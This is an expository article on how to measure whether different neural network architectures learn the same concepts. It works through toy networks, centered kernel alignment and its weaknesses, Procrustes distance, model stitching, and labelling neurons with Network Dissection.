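# Measuring conceptual similarity between neural network architectures

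## What it means for two networks to share a concept

Conceptual similarity is the degree to which two artificial neural networks respond internally to the same properties of their inputs. A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the word "dog", through a long series of sums. The coefficients of those sums are its weights, which a training procedure adjusts using examples. Two networks can name the same photographs correctly by responding to different properties. One may have a part that responds to dogs, while the other responds to fur, or to the lawns where people often photograph dogs. A property that some part of a network responds to is called a concept, and measuring conceptual similarity means finding the extent to which the same concepts recur across networks. *Convergent Learning* (2015) presented an early version of this problem. Networks that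 start from different random weights often perform about equally well, but they could have learned the same features or quite different ones that work as well.

### Layers, neurons and probe images

Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2025), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, write a network as a chain of functions called layers, f = f⁽ᴸ⁾ ∘ … ∘ f⁽¹⁾. Each layer computes a new list of numbers from the previous layer's list. Each position in the list is a neuron, and its value on a given input is the neuron's activation. Most layers compute weighted sums of the incoming numbers, then apply an activation function to each sum. A common choice is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The network's architecture is its design, including the number of layers, their widths and how they are connected, but not the weights set by training.

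Two architectures dominate work on images. A convolutional network slides small filters across the picture, and each filter produces a channel, a map of how strongly its pattern appears at each place. Here each channel counts as one neuron. A vision transformer cuts the picture into patches, treats them as a sequence much as a language model treats words, and passes information between them through attention. A small two-step network follows the attention step. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (Dravid, Bahri and colleagues, 2026) treats the coordinates of the output between those two steps as the transformer's neurons. In both designs a neuron has one activation per place in the image, so getting one number per image requires averaging over the places or picking one.

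To compare two networks, a researcher shows both the same inputs, called the probe dataset, and records the activations of a chosen layer in each. For N inputs and D neurons, these activations form an N × D matrix, called the layer's representation. Each row holds the whole layer's activations on one input, and each column holds one neuron's activations on all the inputs. The rows of the two matrices must correspond to the same inputs in the same order, but the number of columns can differ, so a convolutional network can be compared with a transformer. The probe images often come from ImageNet, which *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) describes as centred on objects, with 1.2 million images in 1,000 classes. Fine-grained datasets divide one kind of thing into close variants, such as bird species or varieties of fruit.

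### Three networks and four images

A probe dataset of four images can show most of the difficulties. The images are, in order, a dog on snow, a dog on grass, a cat on snow and a cat on grass. Network A has a layer of two neurons. The first neuron's activations on the four images, a1 = (1, 1, −1, −1), separate dog from cat, and the second's, a2 = (1, −1, 1, −1), separate snow from grass.

Network B rotates A by 45 degrees and flips the sign of one axis, so b1 = (a1 + a2)/√2 and b2 = (a1 − a2)/√2. Network C keeps A's first neuron, c1 = a1, and its second neuron is c2 = (−1, 1, 1, −1), which is positive when exactly one of "dog" and "snow" is true of the image.

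| Image | a1 | a2 | b1 | b2 | c1 | c2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog on snow | 1 | 1 | √2 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Dog on grass | 1 | −1 | 0 | √2 | 1 | 1 |
| Cat on snow | −1 | 1 | 0 | −√2 | −1 | 1 |
| Cat on grass | −1 | −1 | −√2 | 0 | −1 | −1 |

Some activations are negative because they are taken without a ReLU or after subtracting each neuron's average. All four images are needed because with only the dog on snow and the cat on grass, a1 and a2 would both be (1, −1), and we could not tell a dog neuron from a snow neuron.

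### Why weights and outputs do not settle it

Comparing weights does not work across architectures. A convolutional filter and an attention matrix, for example, are arrays of different shapes, and there is no rule for matching their entries.

Within one architecture, the weight matrices have the same shapes, but the order of the neurons is arbitrary, an observation that *Equivariant Architectures for Learning in Deep Weight Spaces* (2023) credits to Hecht-Nielsen (1990). Suppose a layer computes σ(W₁x), where σ is the activation function, and the next layer multiplies the result by W₂. If a permutation matrix P reorders the neurons, the first layer computes σ(PW₁x), which equals Pσ(W₁x) because σ acts on each coordinate separately. Changing the next layer's weights to W₂P⁻¹ undoes the reordering, so the output is the same for every x. Han, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Weight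 Space Learning*, list this redundancy for plain layered networks, convolutional networks and self-attention. The number of equivalent orderings is the product of the factorials of the layer widths, as *Model Merging* (2026) states, so two hidden layers of ten neurons each allow about 13 trillion. With ReLU, a neuron's incoming weights can also be multiplied by a positive number and its outgoing weights divided by the same number without changing the network's output.

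Reordering the neurons of one network can only partly match them to those of another. Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, trained pairs of small five-layer convolutional networks from different random starts on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. They joined the early layers of one network to the late layers of the other through a connecting layer that could only reorder and rescale neurons. At all but one of the layers they tried, the hybrid came within 10% of the originals' accuracy. When the connecting layer could also mix neurons, the hybrid lost almost no accuracy. This suggests that reordering explains much of the difference between two training runs, but that some of what one network represents with a single neuron, the other represents with a combination of neurons.

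Outputs are easy to compare, but they leave too much out. Suppose each of the three toy networks has a final layer that outputs "dog" or "cat". A's final layer reads a1, C's reads c1, and B's reads b1 + b2, which equals √2 times a1. All three networks classify every image correctly, so their outputs don't show that A has a neuron for snow and C has none. Architecture is no better a guide to shared concepts. *Measuring Neural Network Similarity* (2026), an opinion article, points out that a single architecture with two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output can compute AND, OR or XOR depending on its weights.

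In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) examine how far a network's hidden activations can change while its outputs stay the same. They trained a network with 1,024 hidden ReLU neurons to recognise handwritten digits. They then altered its weights so that the hidden activations for 1,024 training images, taken together, formed a picture of two elephants, while the predicted class of every training image stayed the same. Ordinary training would not produce this pattern, so the experiment is evidence that such changes are possible, but not much evidence of how common they are.

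Their mathematical results narrow the gap somewhat. For linear networks with one hidden layer, they proved that the training data alone determines the similarities between the hidden representations of the inputs in any solution that is most robust to random noise in its weights. But even those solutions are fixed only up to a rotation or reflection, and B differs from A in exactly this way.

*Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks* (2026) gives a modest example involving unmodified networks. Two networks learned the same elliptical boundary, each with an accuracy of about 0.99, but the lines defined by their hidden neurons differed in both position and direction. The comparison pairs neurons by index, so some of the mismatch may only reflect a different ordering of the neurons.

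### Four meanings of "the same concept"

If we can't tell whether two networks share a concept by comparing their weights or outputs, we have to compare their representations. For representations, "shared concept" can refer to four different claims.

Two networks can be said to share a concept if the same word fits a neuron in each. Bau and colleagues assign words to neurons by comparing where in an image a neuron fires with regions that people have labelled. Two networks then share "dog" if each has a neuron with that label. The result is easy to read, but it depends on which concepts people have labelled. As Bau and colleagues acknowledge, a neuron that tracks a sensible concept scores badly if the labelled images lack it. Neurons with the same label can also respond to different things. A "dog" neuron might respond to muzzles in one network and to tails in the other.

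Sharing a concept can mean that a neuron in one network fires on the same inputs as a neuron in the other. Dravid and colleagues measure this by correlating the two neurons' activations over millions of positions in text or images. The method doesn't need a list of named concepts, so two neurons can match perfectly even if nobody has a name for what they detect. But it does require the concept to be represented by a single neuron in each network.

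A looser definition requires only that one network's concept can be computed from any number of the other's neurons. With no limit on the computation, the raw pixels would contain every visual concept, so researchers usually permit only a weighted sum. This kind of sharing can hold in only one direction. In simulations with linear networks, Braun and colleagues found that representations that also carried details irrelevant to the task predicted leaner ones well, and that prediction in the other direction gave their lowest scores.

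Finally, two networks can share concepts in the sense that images with similar representations in one also have similar representations in the other. Centered kernel alignment (CKA), the usual single-number measure, measures this by comparing the relations among images in each network, without matching individual neurons.

These four approaches can give different answers. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) notes that different measures can lead to qualitatively different conclusions about which systems are alike, and takes this as a sign that representational similarity has several dimensions. The toy networks show how. C has one neuron identical to one of A's and another unlike either of A's. B has no neuron in common with A, but each of its two neurons is a mixture of A's two. Whether B or C is more like A depends on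 which of the methods in the following sections is used.

### One concept to a neuron, or several

A neuron is monosemantic if it responds to one concept and polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated ones. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) repeats an example from earlier work of a neuron near the end of ResNet-50, a convolutional network, that responds strongly to both lipstick and wild boars. In the toy example, a1 and a2 are monosemantic, while each of B's neurons responds to both the animal and the ground. Whether a neuron counts as monosemantic depends on the concepts available to describe it. Someone who has only the concepts "dog" and "snow" will consider b1 polysemantic, while someone who counts "dog on snow" as a single concept may consider it largely monosemantic.

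Polysemantic neurons can arise in at least two ways, rotation and superposition, which are easy to confuse. B is polysemantic because of rotation alone. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li et al., 2026) uses nearly the same example, in which turning two perpendicular features by 45 degrees makes every neuron respond to both. No information is lost, and turning the features back restores the original. Superposition occurs when a layer represents more features than it has neurons. Five features in a layer of two neurons cannot all be perpendicular, so their directions overlap and reading one feature picks up traces of others.

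In either case the network still contains the concept, which lies along a direction, a weighted combination of neurons. In network B, "dog against cat" is the direction (b1 + b2)/√2, and its value equals a1 on all four images. Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026) therefore separate what a network represents from how it arranges this over its neurons in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*. Comparing networks neuron by neuron mixes the two, and can lead us to find a difference between networks whose concepts are the same.

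How serious this worry is depends on whether individual neurons have any special role in real networks. They need not have one if the step between two layers is linear. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) points out that if one layer's output is rotated by O and the next layer applies O⁻¹, the function f(x) = W₂O⁻¹OW₁x is unchanged, so a single neuron could stand for anything. ReLU, however, treats the neuron axes differently from all other directions. Godfrey and colleagues showed that the only invertible linear changes that can be applied before a ReLU and undone after it are reorderings and positive rescalings of the neurons, which rules out most rotations.

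Experiments support this. Bau and colleagues took the 256 neurons in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, here trained to recognise scenes, and counted how many distinct concepts matched some neuron. After a random rotation of the layer, the count fell by 80%, although the rotated layer carried the same information. Godfrey and colleagues repeated the test on networks trained on ImageNet. The count again fell with rotation in an ordinary ResNet-50. It did not fall in a version without the ReLU at the end of each block, and it rose in ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional design that also lacks an activation function at that point. The last two networks had far fewer neurons that matched any concept to begin with, so their counts had less room to fall, but the pattern fits the theory that individual neurons are worth singling out mainly where an activation function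 acts on them one by one.

Separately trained networks also seem to learn related axes. *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) compared convolutional networks across random initializations, two architectures and two datasets, and found their neurons more alike than they would be after arbitrary rotations, though not identical.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes how interpretability research has moved from neurons towards directions because many neurons are polysemantic. It adds that if a direction represents a concept, strengthening or suppressing that direction should change the network's behaviour where the concept is relevant. A layer of 256 neurons gives 256 candidates to label or match, but it has infinitely many directions, so any method that works with directions needs a rule for choosing among them.

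## Centered kernel alignment and what it leaves out

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares only the relations among images, so researchers don't need to choose among directions. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues proposed it as a measure for neural networks in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019). Researchers have since used it to compare layers, training methods and whole architectures.

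### From pairs of images to one score

Let X hold the activations of a layer in one network and Y those of a layer in another, with one row per image and one column per neuron. We centre both matrices by subtracting each column's mean. Then we measure how similarly a network responds to two images by taking the dot product of their rows. It is positive when the responses are similar, zero when they are unrelated and negative when they are opposed. Doing this for every pair of images gives the matrix XXᵀ for the first network and YYᵀ for the second. Both have one row and one column per image, however many neurons the layers have.

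To compare the two matrices, we multiply matching entries and add the results. This sum is the trace of XXᵀYYᵀ. Cyclically reordering the factors doesn't change the trace, so the sum also equals ‖YᵀX‖², the squared Frobenius norm of YᵀX, which is the sum of its squared entries. Each entry of YᵀX is the dot product of the activations of one neuron from each network across all the images. The same number therefore measures both how well the image similarities agree and how strongly the neurons of one network vary together with those of the other.

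The sum grows when either network's activations grow, so Kornblith and colleagues divide it by what each network scores against itself:

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

The result is 0 when every neuron in one network is uncorrelated with every neuron in the other, and 1 when the two matrices of image similarities are proportional. This version is called linear CKA, and other versions replace the dot product with a different similarity measure, or kernel. The most common alternative is the RBF kernel, which equals 1 for two identical activation vectors and falls towards 0 as they move apart. Linear and RBF CKA gave similar results in most of the 2019 experiments. Below, "CKA" means linear CKA.

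The columns in the previous section's toy example all have mean zero already. In each of the three networks, the two neurons are uncorrelated and each has a squared length of 4. XᵀX is therefore 4 times the identity matrix, and its norm is √32, so the denominator is 32 for every pair of networks.

| Pair | Dot products between neurons | Sum of squares | CKA | Identical neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
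| A and B | 2√2, 2√2, 2√2, −2√2 | 32 | 1 | None |
| A and C | 4, 0, 0, 0 | 16 | 0.5 | One |

B gets a perfect score because its image similarities match A's. In both, the dog on snow is the opposite of the cat on grass, the dog on grass is the opposite of the cat on snow, and all other pairs are unrelated. Although only C shares a neuron with A, it gets half the score because its dog on snow is the opposite of the cat on snow instead.

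### Why rotation makes no difference

Rotating a representation means multiplying X by a matrix U with UUᵀ = I. The image similarities become XUUᵀXᵀ, which equals XXᵀ, so CKA stays the same. Reordering the neurons and flipping their signs are special cases. Multiplying all activations by one number also leaves CKA unchanged, because the number cancels. But stretching one neuron relative to the others changes the score.

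Kornblith and colleagues chose these properties deliberately. The order of neurons is arbitrary, so a reasonable measure can't depend on it. They give two reasons for ignoring rotation as well. First, rotation preserves all distances between images. Second, if a network's initial weights come from a distribution with no preferred direction, rotating the activations that a layer receives doesn't change the distribution of paths that training can take. The second reason concerns a layer's input and doesn't address the special role that a ReLU gives to the neuron axes of the layer's output.

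Earlier measures ignored more differences between representations than centered kernel alignment does. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) looks for weighted sums of neurons in the two networks that correlate as strongly as possible, and its score does not change under any reversible linear mixing of the neurons, including stretching. Kornblith and colleagues proved that a measure with this property cannot distinguish networks when a layer has at least as many neurons as there are images. If the images' activation vectors are also linearly independent, some linear mixing turns any representation into any other, so every pair of networks must get the same score. For a layer of 2,048 neurons, the measure would need more than 2,048 images to distinguish anything.

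They also argued that stretching discards something real. The principal components of a representation are the perpendicular directions along which its activations vary most, in order of variance. Networks with different random starts develop similar large components, so the relative size of the components is part of what they have in common. CKA keeps this information. If λᵢ and μⱼ are the squared lengths of the two representations along their components, and uᵢ and vⱼ are unit vectors holding each component's pattern over the images, then

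CKA = Σᵢⱼ λᵢ μⱼ ⟨uᵢ, vⱼ⟩² / (√Σᵢ λᵢ² · √Σⱼ μⱼ²)

When two networks share a component, its contribution to the numerator is the product of its variances in the two networks. A shared component with a tenth of another's variance in both networks therefore contributes a hundredth as much. Several of the faults below follow from this weighting.

### Matching layers in 2019

Kornblith and colleagues tested CKA on ten convolutional networks with the same ten-layer design but different random initializations, all trained on CIFAR-10. For each layer in one network, they found the most similar layer in another and counted the match as correct if both were at the same depth. CKA matched layers correctly 99.3% of the time, compared with 45.4% for linear regression from one layer to the other and 15.1% for the best variant of CCA. The gap was much smaller for transformers, where all the measures passed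 the test and one form of CCA did slightly better than most.

Kornblith and colleagues also used CKA to match layers between architectures. The extra layers in deeper networks seemed to fall between the layers they shared with shallower ones, both with and without residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. CKA also showed when extra depth added little. When they repeated each layer eight times, more than half of the network had representations very similar to the last layer's. As a check, they trained a simple classifier on each layer, and accuracy stopped improving less than halfway through the network.

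*No Free Efficiency* (2026) points out that a high CKA between two layers shows that they preserve similar geometry, but does not establish that the later layer passes its input on unchanged. *Deconstructing deep active inference* (2023) warns that CKA can also be overly sensitive to architecture, and so underestimate the similarity between layers of different types, such as convolutional and deconvolutional ones. The paper interprets only changes in such scores, not their level.

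Layer matching is also a relative test. It only requires the right layer to score higher than the wrong ones, so it is little help in interpreting a score of 0.8 by itself. Another of the 2019 results suggests that much of the agreement may reflect the class labels. In the layer before the output, the part that two networks shared had about ten dimensions, and CIFAR-10 has ten classes. The labels alone would push any accurate network to separate ten groups of images, whichever properties it used.

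### One stray image

Suppose we show 1,000 images, 250 of each of the four kinds, to network A and to an exact copy of it. The CKA between them is 1. If we then raise the activation of the copy's dog neuron from 1 to 101 for a single image of a dog on snow, the CKA falls to 0.14, even though the final layer still outputs "dog" for that image and nothing changes for the other 999. The CKA falls because that one image now accounts for most of the variance in the copy's activations.

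Davari et al. (2023), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, studied this kind of weakness systematically. They found that it was often easy to modify representations so that the CKA value changed but the network's behaviour didn't, for example by shifting the activations of a subset of the inputs. A low CKA therefore doesn't imply different behaviour. These results don't establish how often ordinary training produces such outliers, but someone comparing two real networks can check for their effect by removing the most extreme images and recomputing the score. An RBF kernel also limits the effect of any one image, since no similarity can exceed 1, but it doesn't guarantee protection against changes designed to move the score.

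By contrast, small changes spread over many images barely lower CKA. *The System Prompt Illusion* (2026) shows that for a small change E to the centred activations, 1 − CKA is at most about 2‖E‖²/‖XᵀX‖. This bound depends on the square of the change, so a change one tenth the size has a bound one hundredth as large. Any smooth score that reaches its maximum when two representations are identical will be flat near that maximum. Two representations with a CKA of 0.99 can therefore differ more than one might expect from the score.

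### Directions with little variance

Suppose that the standard deviation of A's dog neuron were three times that of its snow neuron. Deleting the snow neuron would remove one of the network's two concepts, but the remaining representation would still have a CKA of 0.994 with the original.

Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, found the same thing in BERT, a language model. They deleted principal components from its last layer, starting with the smallest, and after each step trained a simple classifier on the remaining activations to judge whether a sentence from a film review was favourable. They counted the deletion as detectable once it changed the similarity score by more than training from a different random start did. CKA detected it only after they had deleted 97% of the components, when the classifier's accuracy had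 already dropped from 80% to 63% (guessing would give 50%). The 97% figure depends partly on how much two training runs of BERT differ, but they judged other measures against the same kind of baseline, and those did better. A weighted form of CCA detected the deletion at about 55% of components, when accuracy was still 75%.

Ding and colleagues recommend the orthogonal Procrustes distance instead. It rotates one representation to fit the other as closely as possible, then sums the squared differences that remain. Its threshold in the BERT experiment was about 85%, at an accuracy of 70%. For the toy deletion above, the Procrustes distance is 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 2, whereas 1 − CKA is 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is because CKA multiplies squared variations together, while Procrustes compares the variations themselves.

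They then ranked modified and unmodified representations by their similarity to the most accurate one, and compared this ranking with the differences in accuracy. When the representations differed in the number of deleted components, the rank correlation was 0.75 for CKA, 0.86 for Procrustes and 0.87 for weighted CCA. When they differed in depth, CKA scored slightly higher than Procrustes, with 0.88 against 0.86 on one language task and 0.91 against 0.89 on another. Procrustes was the more consistent measure in these tests, though not always the best.

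The weighting can also hide concepts that two networks share. Suppose network D has both of A's neurons and a third that is C's second neuron with activations three times as large. D contains an exact copy of A, but their CKA is only 0.16. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) derives the general case, in which one network has the same k-dimensional representation as another, plus strong noise in many additional neurons. Their CKA over P inputs then falls to the order of √(k/P) or less, which is about 0.04 for two dimensions and 1,000 inputs. CKA is symmetric, so it can't show that one network contains the other's concepts and more. Procrustes is also symmetric and doesn't solve this problem. Solving it requires a directional measure, such as how well D's neurons predict A's.

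### Few images and many neurons

The score of 0.5 for A and C is less informative than it looks, because it is the lowest CKA possible on four images for two networks that each have two uncorrelated, equally strong neurons. Centring leaves only three independent directions. Each network's neurons span a plane in this three-dimensional space, and two planes through the origin always share at least a line. If we chose such networks at random, their CKA would average two thirds.

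Real comparisons have the same problem when there are many neurons and few inputs. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, give an approximate formula for the CKA of two unrelated random matrices with N inputs and P₁ and P₂ neurons. It simplifies to √(P₁/(P₁+N+1)) · √(P₂/(P₂+N+1)), which approaches 1 as the numbers of neurons grow relative to the number of inputs. Two layers of 2,048 random neurons would have a CKA of about 0.67 on 1,000 images and 0.17 on 10,000.

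Murphy and colleagues showed this effect when they compared two convolutional networks, ResNet18 and CORnet-S, with recordings of people's brains as they looked at pictures of objects. The analysis used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) recordings for 720 pictures and magnetoencephalography (MEG) recordings for 1,854. They repeated each comparison with the brain responses shuffled across pictures, and again with random numbers in place of the responses. Ordinary CKA was high even for the random numbers. For the MEG recordings, it was the same whether or not the responses were shuffled, so those scores gave no evidence that brain and network responded alike to the same picture.

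The correction replaces the sums in the numerator and denominator with unbiased estimates, mainly by leaving out the diagonals of the two similarity matrices, where each image is compared with itself. In the comparison of A with C, the entire numerator comes from the diagonals. The debiased score for that pair is −0.5, while random pairs average 0, so on four images these two networks are less alike than expected by chance, even though they share a neuron. With 250 images of each kind, the debiased score would be very close to 0.5, because a shared neuron would no longer be expected by chance. In the brain study, debiased CKA was zero for random and shuffled data. It remained slightly positive for the fMRI recordings but not for MEG.

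*Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020) also removes the diagonals, and it processes the images in small batches to avoid holding all activations in memory. Using more images helps too. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) varied the number of ImageNet images from 1 to 40 per class and found that most versions of CKA stabilised by 10 per class, or 10,000 in all. A narrow RBF kernel, which depends more on each image's nearest neighbours, needed 30,000. This is the easiest of CKA's faults to fix, and a study that reports ordinary CKA on a few hundred images without a shuffled control provides little evidence of similarity.

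### Similarity that comes from the images

A larger sample doesn't help if the similarity comes from the images themselves. Two photographs of snow have many bright pixels in common, and almost any network will give them similar activations. In *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022) found that this produces spuriously high scores even for networks with random weights. They correct for it with covariate adjustment regression. They predict each network's matrix of image similarities from the similarities among the raw inputs, subtract the prediction, and compare what is left. The corrected score still doesn't change under rotation, and it followed functional similarity between networks more closely than the original score did. But if both networks have learned to detect snow and snow is easy to see in the pixels, the adjustment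 may subtract part of a concept that they share.

Correlated properties within an image cause a related error. A network with a neuron for muzzles and another with a neuron for tails will respond to nearly the same photographs, since dogs usually have both. Their CKA will be high although they rely on different parts of the dog. *If you've trained one you've trained them all* (2022) proposes to break the correlation by making new images for each network. The procedure starts with a picture of one class, such as a bird, and alters it step by step until the network's activations match those for a target picture of another class, such as a dog. For a network that detects only tails, the result should be a bird with a dog's tail but no muzzle. This image activates the tail neuron but not the other network's muzzle neuron.

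Across nine architectures trained on ImageNet, the average CKA was 0.67 on ordinary pictures and much lower on these altered ones. This is good evidence that ordinary pictures overstate how far networks rely on the same properties. The size of the drop is harder to interpret because an ordinary network will often classify a bird as a dog after changes too faint for people to notice. The altered pictures may therefore isolate peculiarities of that network rather than recognizable features such as a tail. Robust networks, which are trained to resist such faint changes, were much more alike.

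*Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (2025) repeated the comparison. It confirmed the high similarity of robust networks in some settings, but not consistently across datasets. The networks' predictions also didn't converge as the networks became more robust. A later section covers how the choice of images and training method changes the score.

### How CKA fares against other measures

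*ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that ran 24 similarity measures through six tests on 14 architectures and seven datasets of images, text and graphs. Two tests correlate representational similarity with differences in the networks' accuracy and in their individual outputs. For three others, the researchers trained each group of networks differently, and a good measure should rate networks from the same group as more alike than networks from different groups. The last test checks whether a measure rates neighbouring layers as more alike than distant ones.

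No measure ranked first for every type of data. CKA ranked first for language but eighth for images and eleventh for graphs. The best measure for images was Jaccard similarity, which measures how much a picture's nearest neighbors in one network overlap with its nearest neighbors in the other.

The test closest to the question of shared concepts uses shortcuts. The researchers added an artificial feature to the training data that always gave away the right answer for one group of networks, never did so reliably for another, and did so for a fixed share of the examples for the rest. They then compared the networks on data where the feature was random. For ResNet18 on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, CKA separated the groups perfectly, with a score of 1.00, but so did many other measures, which suggests that this test was fairly easy. For BERT on film reviews, CKA scored 0.38, and the best measures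 reached only 0.64. CKA can therefore detect that networks depend on different features, at least when an artificial feature makes the difference large, but it doesn't identify the feature.

Bo, Soni and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence*, compared similarity measures by how well they track the models' behaviour. They took 19 image models, trained a simple classifier on each one's activations, and recorded its decisions on 20 datasets, some with distorted images and some with new tasks. They compared the models' decisions in ten ways, including which classes each model confused and which images it got wrong. Linear CKA and the Procrustes distance agreed best with these behavioural comparisons. Linear prediction of one model's neurons from another's, which is common in neuroscience, agreed only moderately.

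This favourable result seems to conflict with Davari et al., who changed CKA values without changing the networks' behaviour, and with the insensitivity that Ding and colleagues found. Much of the conflict arises because the studies compared different kinds of networks. Bo and colleagues used models from different architectural families and included untrained ones, which CKA and Procrustes clearly separated from the rest. Untrained networks also behave very differently from trained ones, so this contrast probably explains part of the agreement with behaviour. Ding and colleagues also tested a much harder case, 100 small ResNets that differed only in their random initialisation. They checked whether similarity in any layer predicted differences in accuracy on corrupted images. The rank correlation was 0.04 for CKA and 0.06 for Procrustes. CKA seems to be a reasonable guide to large differences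 between networks, but a poor one when the networks all perform well.

### Model stitching

Model stitching measures similarity by testing whether one network can use another's representation. Godfrey and colleagues, for example, built hybrids from the early layers of one network and the late layers of another. Training adjusts only the layer that connects them. If the hybrid is nearly as accurate as the original networks, the late layers can use the other network's representation. The connecting layer is usually limited to weighted sums of neurons, because a more powerful one could solve the task by itself.

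For the toy networks, stitching A to the final layer of B works perfectly, since the connection only has to rotate A's activations. Stitching A to the final layer of C works just as well, although the CKA is 0.5, because C's final layer reads only the dog neuron, which A also has. The result would be different if the task were to tell snow from grass, because the ground in C depends on whether its two neurons have the same sign, and no weighted sum of them gets more than three of the four images right. The result of stitching therefore depends on the task, which CKA does not use, and on the direction in which we join the networks.

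Bansal and colleagues and Csiszárik and colleagues, both in 2021, stitched together networks trained on the same task under different settings and lost little accuracy. These results are compatible with the networks recognising different features, as well as with the stronger conclusion that all successful networks learn functionally similar representations. A late layer that depends only on whether the picture shows a dog will work with input from a network that recognises muzzles or from one that recognises tails, as long as the two networks agree on the test images. Work on robust networks fits the weaker interpretation. *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* traced the differences between robust networks' predictions to the final classification layer, and retraining only that layer brought the predictions closer together.

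Stitching tests whether one representation can replace another for a particular purpose. Davari's stray images would pass this test because the late layers still produce the right answers, but the test would catch the loss of a small component that the task needs. It does not show which concepts the two representations share.

### The limit that corrections do not remove

Most of the faults above have at least a partial remedy. An unbiased estimate corrects for having few images, and an adjustment for input similarity corrects for the structure of the dataset. Altered images help separate properties that occur together, and the Procrustes distance is more sensitive to small components. None of these remedies changes the score of A against B, because each keeps the invariance to rotation.

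Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026) show in *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* that CKA can miss differences in how a trained network's neurons are organised. They trained a small convolutional network to recognise handwritten digits, 20 times in the usual way and 20 times with an extra training term that pushed neurons to specialise in single digits. Accuracy was about 98.5% in both groups. CKA between the specialised and ordinary networks was 0.976, the same as between ordinary networks. They also compared how the neurons were organised, using a measure built on the Gromov–Wasserstein distance, which compares two sets using only the distances within each. That score fell from 0.958 between ordinary networks to 0.502 between specialised and ordinary ones.

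The two kinds of network also worked differently. In the specialised ones, neurons that preferred the same digit had stronger connections with each other, and the pathways for different digits overlapped less. On heavily blurred digits, the specialised networks were 28% accurate, against 32% for the ordinary ones. This difference in accuracy is small, and the researchers deliberately produced the specialisation in a small network with an easy task. They conclude only that measures like CKA describe how well a population of neurons can be read out, and leave its internal organisation undetermined. This is a serious gap for anyone who wants to know which neurons carry out a computation.

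CKA's invariance to rotation is a strength if concepts are directions rather than single neurons. In that case, a score of 1 is correct for A and B, because B has a direction for dogs and a direction for snow and so represents everything A does. On this view, the specialised digit networks also represent the same things as the ordinary ones, in a different arrangement. Polysemantic neurons and superposition suggest that many concepts are spread over several neurons. The argument is less convincing where a ReLU acts on single neurons, since Bau and colleagues found that rotating such a layer destroyed most of the matches between neurons and named concepts.

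But even if concepts are directions, the score doesn't show which ones two networks share. C shares the dog neuron with A and scores 0.5. A network that kept A's snow neuron and replaced the dog neuron with C's second neuron would also score 0.5. Sharing more concepts doesn't necessarily raise the score either, since D has both of A's concepts and scores 0.16.

Some of the missing information is present until the last step of the calculation, when we square and add the entries of YᵀX. Those entries form a table with one number for each pair of neurons. For A and C, the table has a single nonzero entry, for the two dog neurons. For A and B, all four entries are equally large, so we can't identify a matching pair from the table until we rotate one of the networks. Neither table contains the label "dog", which we could give a1 only because we knew what was in the four images.

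## Comparing networks by the words attached to their neurons

Labels, the words or short phrases that describe what neurons respond to, let us compare two networks without pairing up their neurons. In most labelling methods, we choose a probe dataset and a list of candidate concepts, record every neuron's activations on the dataset, and score each neuron against each candidate. Each neuron then gets its best-scoring concept as a label if the score passes a threshold. The methods differ mainly in how they compute the score and where the candidates come from.

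### Overlap between a neuron and a concept

The simplest score, intersection over union (IoU), is the number of images on which the neuron fires and the concept is present, divided by the number on which at least one of these is true. In the toy networks, a neuron counts as firing when its activation is positive.

| Neuron | Fires on | "Dog" | "Cat" | "Snow" | "Grass" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a1, c1 | Both dogs | 1 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
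| a2 | Both snow images | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 | 0 |
| b1 | Dog on snow | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| b2 | Dog on grass | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| c2 | Dog on grass, cat on snow | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

The neuron a1 fits "dog" perfectly. But b1 fires on only one of the two dog images and one of the two snow images, so "dog" and "snow" tie with an overlap of 1/2 each. Two unrelated properties that are each true of half the images should have an overlap of 1/3, since a quarter of the images have both and three quarters have at least one. So c2, with an overlap of 1/3, fits no word on the list better than chance. The score also ignores low activations, so a1 has zero overlap with "cat" even though its value is as informative about cats as about dogs.

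In Network Dissection, Bau and colleagues applied this score to positions within images rather than to whole images. Their probe dataset, Broden, combines several collections in which people had marked where objects, parts and materials appear, along with labels for scenes, textures and colours. For each neuron, they enlarged its activation map to the size of the image and marked the positions with the highest 0.5% of its activations over the whole dataset. If M(x) is the marked region in image x and L(x) is the region labelled with a concept, then

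IoU = Σₓ |M(x) ∩ L(x)| / Σₓ |M(x) ∪ L(x)|

They called a neuron a detector for a concept if this exceeded 0.04, and kept only the best concept for each neuron.

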